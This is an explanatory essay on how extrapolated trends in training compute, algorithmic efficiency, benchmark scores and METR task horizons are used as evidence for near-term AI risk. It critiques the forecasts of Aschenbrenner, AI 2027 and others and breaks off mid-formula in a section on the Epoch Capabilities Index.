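# Trend extrapolation of compute, algorithms and task horizons as evidence for AI risk

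## How a trend line becomes an argument for danger

Trend extrapolation means estimating a quantity's future value by assuming that it will keep growing at the steady rate seen so far. In the debate about AI risk, people use it to argue that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe are only a few years away. They extend trends in the computing power that goes into AI systems, the efficiency of the algorithms behind them, their test scores, or the length of the tasks they can complete.

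A well-known example is the main chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots each AI model's release date against the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, managed tasks of a few seconds, GPT-4 tasks of a few minutes, and the best models of early 2025 tasks of about an hour. Within the week, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the line and projected that, if the trend held, models would succeed at half of multi-week tasks by late 2028 and half of multi-month projects two years later. Todd took this as perhaps the best single piece of evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI roughly means AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do. AI that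 could carry out weeks of research engineering could also speed up AI research, and the better AI that resulted could speed it up further, a feedback loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion.

Todd thought it more likely than not that the trend would last until 2028, but he named several reasons why it might stop, or might matter less than it seemed to. People who share the chart rarely include these reservations, and a summary of the post makes him sound more certain than he was.

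### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances stand for equal additions, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from two to three. The data run from seconds to hours. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall with one hour at the top, a two-second task would sit a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, and six years of progress would look like a flat line with a sudden spike at the end. On a logarithmic chart, the same data form close to a straight line.

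A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, in which the quantity doubles in every period of a fixed length. That period is the doubling time, d. If the quantity starts at x₀, its value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The line reaches a threshold x at time t = d · log₂(x/x₀). Suppose that AI could do one-hour tasks in March 2025 and that the threshold is a month of human work, which METR counts as 167 hours. That is about 7.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, roughly the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, the line reaches the threshold in the middle of 2029. At four months per doubling, it does so in the late summer of 2027. An error in the starting point changes the date much less. If the true figure in March 2025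 was half an hour, the line reaches the threshold only one doubling time later. This is why people who extend these lines argue more about the slope than about where the latest model stands.

Many writers count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, instead of doublings. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates the scale by noting that a twelve-foot tyrannosaur is less than one order of magnitude taller than a two-foot rooster. One order of magnitude is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings, so growth of half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of √10, or about three) means one doubling about every 7.2 months. Growth of a full order of magnitude a year means one doubling about every 3.6 months.

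METR's seven-month doubling time for task length converts to about half an order of magnitude a year, which is close to the rate forecasters often quote for the growth of training compute. The similar rates don't establish a link between the two trends, which measure different quantities.

### What the lines measure

Most of the systems on these charts are language models, which take in a text and output, for every word in their vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. As Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a separate training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that word more probable. Doing this over a large share of the text on the internet takes an immense number of arithmetic operations, and that number is the model's training compute.

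Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as code that must pass tests. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction.

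A model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers add a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds their output back to it, so it can take one step after another. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

Researchers track three kinds of trend. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference date, so a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations counts as a tenfold increase. Benchmark scores give the share of a test that a model gets right. Because the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one test (known as saturation), researchers also fit a single score to each model's results on many benchmarks. The main index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The time horizon, plotted on METR's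 chart, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, while scores and task horizons measure what the model can do on a test. None of the three measures danger, so a warning based on any of them requires several more steps of argument.

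### Four premises

The argument from a trend line to danger has four premises, any one of which can be false while the other three are true. The measurement premise is that the charted quantity has grown steadily and tracks AI capability. The continuation premise is that this growth will continue until the date in question. The translation premise is that reaching a given value on the chart means having a given real-world ability, such as automating AI research. The danger premise is that this ability brings a serious risk of catastrophe.

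The trend line may not measure AI ability accurately. If developers trained their models on the tasks in a benchmark, the line would climb on schedule while the ability to do unfamiliar tasks lagged behind. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly regularly with human time, so the finding affects only part of the trend line. Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*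 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports both fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. An AI with a true one-month horizon might be as dangerous as the argument supposes, but the chart could still be a poor guide to how near it is.

The usual objection to extrapolating a trend is that every exponential curve eventually flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, where cases multiply until most people have had the disease and then level off in an S-shape. The essay calls the objection "technically true". But the objection doesn't establish when the flattening will start, and an argument about 2028 still holds if it starts in 2035. Growth can also speed up. In January 2026, when the longest measured task horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the long-run trend to somewhat less than 20 hours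 by the end of the year, then raised her median guess to 24 in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too cautious.

Translation means applying the chart to actual work, but the tasks behind METR's line are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and most jobs are nothing like that. For its November 2026 update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which is real research work with no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most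 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more generally that the benchmark line overstates performance on real work, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that he reads as showing far shorter horizons on real research tasks. If he is right, the line may be accurate and may keep rising, and AI that could automate research may still be dangerous, but that ability would arrive at a far higher value on the chart than forecasters assume.

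No one knows what measured horizon an AI would need to match the best human coders, and some estimates are surprisingly high. When the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario asked its forecasters, Eli Lifland gave a range that extended to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that he doubted METR's tasks represent real ones well, so 1,200 years on METR's scale might equal a few months in practice.

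Unlike the other premises, the danger premise has no chart that bears on it directly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) moves within a few lines from a "naive extrapolation", on which full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) may be less than a year away, to the expectation that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone. The extrapolation rests on measured rates, but the expectation of catastrophe rests on beliefs about whether developers could control such systems and what uncontrolled systems would do, so someone might accept every number in the post and still reject it. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the transition might go well. He also lists four possibilities that between them put each of the other premises in doubt: the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, governments could stop the labs, and the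 effects could be smaller than expected.

The conclusion needs all four premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This is the chance that the argument holds, not the chance of catastrophe, because AI could become dangerous in a way that no chart captures. Refuting a premise therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. A warning can also be justified without near certainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises governments to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

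### Who argues this way

People who share METR's chart often claim more for it than METR does. Gary Marcus's critical response, *The latest AI scaling graph*, noted that posts on social media applied the findings to tasks in general, a claim METR's paper never makes. More careful users also go beyond METR. Philip Fox's explainer for policymakers from early 2026, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extends the line to year-long tasks in 2031 and suggests that an AI at that point might solve any task a human can solve in the relevant field. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's paper, had already called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" in a 2026 METR note on the chart's limitations, partly because long human projects usually involve working with other people and METR's tasks do not. He stands by the long-run slope and by 2030 as the date when a straight line reaches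 one month of work.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same chart in a larger forecast. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years, and it has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. One method in the accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. In response to criticism that it relies too heavily on straight lines, the group says a straight line is a good place to start. Its own forecast allows the trend to curve and treats the threshold as uncertain. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland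 and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. By November 2026 the group had nonetheless moved its forecasts earlier, because METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now predicts that AI will outperform the best human research teams at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

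The essay that made this style of argument famous predates METR's chart and rests on effective compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *From GPT-4 to AGI* in June 2024 as part of a series called *Situational Awareness*. There he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and says that believing so takes only a belief in "straight lines on a graph". But the graph shows effective compute, which is an input, so the forecast also depends on an assumption about how compute translates into ability. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, a comparison he calls highly imperfect, and expects another increase in effective compute of the same size to bring another jump in ability of the same size.

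## Effective compute and the counting of orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on whether anyone can measure effective compute and on what more of it buys. The exact definition compares two ways of training a model, one from a reference date and one newer. Suppose that a developer trains a model with the newer method, using F arithmetic operations, and that the old method would have needed A times as many operations to produce an equally good model. The model's effective compute is then

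E = A · F

If a developer uses 10²⁵ operations and methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 terms. Effective compute (E) is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by the number of operations (F). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, log₁₀ E = log₁₀ A + log₁₀ F, so forecasters can add the orders of magnitude from each source.

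A developer can calculate F from its chips and the hours they ran, but A can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from how well models perform. When they write A as a single number, they assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner counts three kinds of gain: physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He starts with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He uses Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). About half of those OOMs came in one year, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre for GPT-3, a jump he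 calls unusual. Over the previous decade and a half, the compute used to train leading systems had grown by about half an OOM a year.

His best data on algorithms come from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Between 2012 and 2021 the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on it fell by about half an OOM a year, and Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models. By the time of GPT-4 the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so he relies on indirect signs. For example, OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its launch as it had once charged for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far better. From such signs he estimates that algorithms contributed 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

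He then projects both to the end of 2027. Another 2 OOMs of physical compute would take a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which he thinks very likely. A third OOM would take a cluster costing over $100 billion, which he thinks plausible. His figures, in OOMs, are as follows.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
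| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling, not counted | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best guess of 5 OOMs is a 100,000-fold increase. Half an OOM a year from each source gives only 4 OOMs over four years. The total comes close to 5 if the count runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027, which is nearly five years, or if compute grows faster than its trend. The earlier jump was at least 4.5 OOMs, so a second jump as large would require an increase in the middle or upper part of his range. An increase of 4 OOMs would be smaller than the earlier jump by a factor of three or more, and an increase of 3, the bottom of the range, by a factor of 30 or more.

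### Unhobbling has no unit

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling off his main graph and says it is hard to put on the same scale as the other two gains, but he does give some figures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and in an early OpenAI experiment raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. On mathematics, prompting a model to reason step by step can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. Agent software raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. An Epoch AI survey found such techniques typically worth 5 to 30 times more compute on many benchmarks.

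Each of these exchange rates between a technique and compute holds only for the test used to measure it. The factor of 100 is based on which answers people preferred, and the same training might not improve the model at its original task of predicting the next word. Some abilities have no exchange rate because no amount of training compute can provide them. For example, a model that cannot open a web browser cannot find today's news.

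Later models show how much a chart of effective compute can leave out. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic's chief science officer points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to the Anthropic figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Ranking the three models by pretraining loss alone would therefore have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

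Reasoning models also use much more compute on each question, which a count of training operations doesn't include either. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks this extra thinking has probably sped up AI progress in general. He adds that some recent models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever used in training. Aschenbrenner foresaw something similar. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking can replace 1 OOM of training, and he guessed that if language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking might have the same effect as 3 OOMs more training. That would equal the top of his range for physical compute, and his total doesn't include it.

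### From schoolchild to AI researcher

Aschenbrenner translates effective compute into ability by comparing what each model could do with what schoolchildren can do. GPT-2, his preschooler, could produce a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 wrote coherent paragraphs and did very basic arithmetic, like a child in elementary school. GPT-4 did better than the great majority of high-school students on their own exams. He reasons that a second jump of 4.5 to 6 OOMs should lead to the level of PhDs and experts, and that an AI at that level could do the work of an AI researcher.

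Part of this has good support. Test results tend to rise regularly with compute, and Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding of a consistent trend in coding scores across six orders of magnitude. But this trend doesn't show how high a model must score before it can do research, so the argument relies on comparing models to schoolchildren to fill that gap.

School years work as a scale for children because a child's abilities grow more or less together, but a model's abilities don't. GPT-4 passed exams that most teenagers would fail, yet on METR's chart it managed only tasks that take people a few minutes, while a competent teenager can work on a project for an afternoon. Grading the models on working alone, instead of on exams, would have produced a different trend line over the same OOMs. Even for exams, the step from preschool to high school may not be equal to the step from high school to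 original research, since most children make the first in about 14 years and few adults ever do original research.

Aschenbrenner answers that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence already and lacked memory, tools and time to think, which unhobbling would supply. Models have gained tools and far more time to think since he wrote. But his answer relies mostly on unhobbling, the gain he cannot count. If the models of 2027 passed every exam and still couldn't do research, he could blame too little unhobbling and keep the rest of the theory. He allows for this outcome, in which the world is stuck with expert chatbots, and also for a stall if developers run out of text to train on.

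Aschenbrenner also has an argument that doesn't depend on comparing models to schoolchildren. He says nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the first 12 OOMs above GPT-4. If effective compute grows by 5 OOMs before the end of 2027, the chance of crossing the threshold by then is 5/12, or about 42%. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, would give at most 5% in four years. On this view, this decade is unusually likely to bring AGI because it covers so many OOMs. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade, it may be a long way off, since spending cannot keep growing at this rate.

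The argument shows why the speed of growth matters even to someone with no idea where the threshold is. But its numbers depend almost entirely on the assumed range, so doubling the range halves the probability. The argument also assumes that some amount of effective compute would be enough, given suitable unhobbling.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

The direct way to measure A is to train models with old and new methods until they perform equally well, then compare the operations used. This is very expensive for large models, so most estimates come from published results. Aschenbrenner's rate for language models goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters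 and D is the amount of training text. The paper treats better algorithms as if they enlarged N and D, estimates how fast these "effective" quantities grew, and adds the two growth rates.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to 0.43 OOM a year, which Aschenbrenner rounds up to 0.5. The interval is equivalent to 0.25 to 0.80 OOM a year, or 1 to 3.2 OOMs over four years, which is almost exactly the range he allows. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, algorithms contributed about half as much over the whole period as the growth in compute did.

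That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and because it measures text prediction it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score, S, which they fitted to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

S = k · ln F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each family, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor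 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is 0.78 OOM.

They needed the families because compute and algorithms improved at the same time. If ln F grows by h each year and b grows by g, then S grows by kh + g. The record of leading models shows only that sum, so any split between compute and algorithms with the same total fits it equally well.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k. In their data, the scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, while by an Epoch AI estimate the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so h is about 1.41. If k is 0.20, the value from Llama 2, compute accounts for 0.28 of the 0.55 units and algorithms for the other 0.27, and the compute needed to reach a given score falls about fourfold a year. If k is 0.12, the value from Llama 3.1, compute accounts for only 0.17 units and algorithms for 0.38,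 and the compute needed falls about 24-fold a year. The small change in k has such a large effect because k is in an exponent. Across all the model families, their estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year. They distrust the highest values but have not found a reason to exclude them.

Companies' choices can distort estimates further. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a company decides how much compute to use knowing things about its algorithms that outsiders don't. If companies with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, a statistician will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If companies use better algorithms to save compute, the estimate will be too high. In his simulation, the estimate could be off by a factor of up to four in either direction.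 In his summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, he also cites experimental results as what he calls weak evidence that the 2024 estimate was too high by a factor of nine.

The sixfold figure also can't simply replace the half-OOM rate in Aschenbrenner's table. Ho and colleagues scored finished models, some of them reasoning models, so their 0.78 OOM a year already includes part of what he calls unhobbling. Adding a separate allowance for unhobbling would count some gains twice.

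### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT measured algorithmic progress directly in small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute a model then needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies. Their experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and adding other researchers' results brought the total to less than 100. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient.

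They found most of the missing gain in changes that help more as training runs get larger. The biggest was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contribute only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

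They extrapolated a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's trends is a quarter larger or smaller than they measured, the two changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers change. Careful tuning might also make the LSTM look better. They did not test better training data or reinforcement learning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that leaving out data is a serious gap. They trained small models using the public data and public recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 0.27 OOM a year.

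If gains depend on scale, A changes with F. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one grows with the cube root of compute, so a thousandfold larger training run makes the advantage ten times as large. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by 60% a year even if nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate almost the same rate, 63%, for modern transformers with one later refinement, compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their measured rate of progress is zero. A chart that uses a 2012 method as its baseline can therefore keep showing exponential algorithmic progress in years when researchers find nothing new.

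Aschenbrenner's two rows are then no longer independent. If physical compute grows more slowly than he expects, the measured gain from algorithms will probably also be smaller, because some of it came from the growth of compute. Low outcomes in the two rows would tend to occur together, which makes the extremes of his 3-to-6 range more likely than if the rows varied separately.

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate productivity as the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this comparison and rejects the simple product of algorithms and compute as a model of AI capability. It considers an extreme alternative in which even a large improvement in algorithms achieves little without enough compute to use it.

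The size of the distortion depends on how often researchers update the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, a period in which compute may grow threefold rather than many-thousandfold. In his invented example, a company measures a gain of about 3 if it lets compute grow and 2.5 if it holds compute fixed. If he is right about the method, the objection greatly weakens decade-long estimates but only slightly weakens the companies' internal figures. He has no company data to confirm his guess and asks the companies to publish some.

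Other researchers get much higher rates by asking how quickly later developers can catch up with an earlier model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The main estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | OOMs a year |
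|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 0.27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score of leading models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 0.78 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |

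Over four years, these rates add up to between 1 and 7 OOMs. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from measuring different things. The two highest rates include gains made after pretraining, and the lowest was measured with compute fixed far below that of any leading model. A forecaster who uses a rate from this table also has to use its definition of progress.

### Anthropic's figures and the count of physical compute

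Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithms to contribute about equally. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

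A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs more, depending on which end of the GPT-4 estimate is right. At half an OOM a year, the largest training runs should have grown by about 1.8 OOMs, or roughly 70-fold, between GPT-4's release and late 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall well below the compute trend that Aschenbrenner extended, though other companies' largest runs may still be on it.

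A forecast based only on physical compute would have greatly underestimated these models. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, using their average value of k, 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs of extra compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.15 to 0.42 units. GPT-5 was already 1.05 units above GPT-4 in 2025.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of total growth in effective compute is better supported than his estimates of its components. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to be on his line of one OOM of effective compute a year, algorithms must have supplied the remaining 2.6 to 3.3 OOMs since GPT-4. That is 0.7 to 0.9 OOM a year, or a five- to eightfold annual gain, which is close to the sixfold estimate. The match is weak confirmation because the range around that estimate is 1 to 50, but it shows that he could be wrong about the sources of growth and still be roughly right about the total.

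Kaplan's figures also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. Outside researchers treat algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so they underestimate it if they overestimate the compute of recent models. If their compute estimate for a 2026 model is five times too high and their estimate for its predecessor is right, they understate the efficiency gained between the two by a factor of five.

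Physical compute is still important, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and if the value of an algorithm grows with scale, small experiments can miss the best ones. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to its future progress than the size of its largest training run. A slowdown in the supply of chips could slow AI progress by slowing this research.

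backslashN worries that many proposals for international AI agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. If frontier models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, developers outside such monitoring could reach that ability sooner than those proposals allow for.

Effective compute provides less independent evidence when more of its growth comes from algorithms. Forecasters can estimate physical compute years ahead from chip orders and construction plans, but they learn how much algorithms contributed only afterwards, by testing models and subtracting what compute explains. A forecast that rests mostly on algorithmic progress is therefore an extrapolation of past test results in different units, and it can be no more reliable than those tests.

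## Benchmark scores and capability indexes

The simplest of those tests is a single benchmark, and its scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't go above 100%. While a benchmark is new, most of its questions are too hard, and scores stay close to what guessing would give. Scores then climb steeply before leveling off near the maximum. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows a benchmark called MMLU through this cycle. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing gets 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, a rise of about 14 points a year. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, although a straight line at the earlier rate would have passed 100% in 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score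 much above 93% without cheating. The test had saturated, with the leading models all scoring between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise.

An S-shaped logistic curve suits such data better than a straight line, but early scores don't reveal which logistic curve a test will follow. Suppose that a new test has 300 problems, that models start at 1%, and that the score at first grows about fourfold a year. If the answer key is correct, the ceiling is 100%. If the key is wrong for 40% of the problems, the ceiling is 60%. With a ceiling of L percent, the score after t years is

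score = L / (1 + (L − 1) · 4^(−t))

| Years | Score with a 100% ceiling | Score with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% |
| 3 | 39% | 31% |
| 4 | 72% | 49% |
| 5 | 91% | 57% |

After one year the curves differ by a fraction of a single problem, and after four years by about 70 problems.

Even when the ceiling is known, small differences in early scores greatly change the forecast. Suppose models solve 2% of the problems at first and 4% a year later. The odds of success (problems solved divided by problems not solved) have roughly doubled, and if they keep growing at that rate, the score four years after the start is 26%. If models had solved 6% after the first year, only six more problems, the same method would give 66%. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially difficult before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

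### FrontierMath

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, rose from the low end of the scale to the high end in less than two years. Experts wrote its 350 original problems, many of which could take a human specialist hours or days, according to Our World in Data (2026). Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems, and Tier 4 contained 50 exceptionally difficult ones. Models can run Python code while they work and get no credit for partly correct answers. Only 12 problems are public, so developers can't easily train their models on the rest.

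When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts puts the best score at 94% by September, far above his prediction. Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the hardest problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Fable 5 88%.

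The test changed while scores were rising. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected set of 338 in June 2026. The correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models much the same. Scores from before and after the correction therefore come from slightly different tests, but the correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 10% on the whole tier would mean only about 17% on the sound problems.

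At 94%, FrontierMath is close to saturation. The next model can gain at most six points, however much better it is.

### Joining many benchmarks into one line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Its formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

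score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

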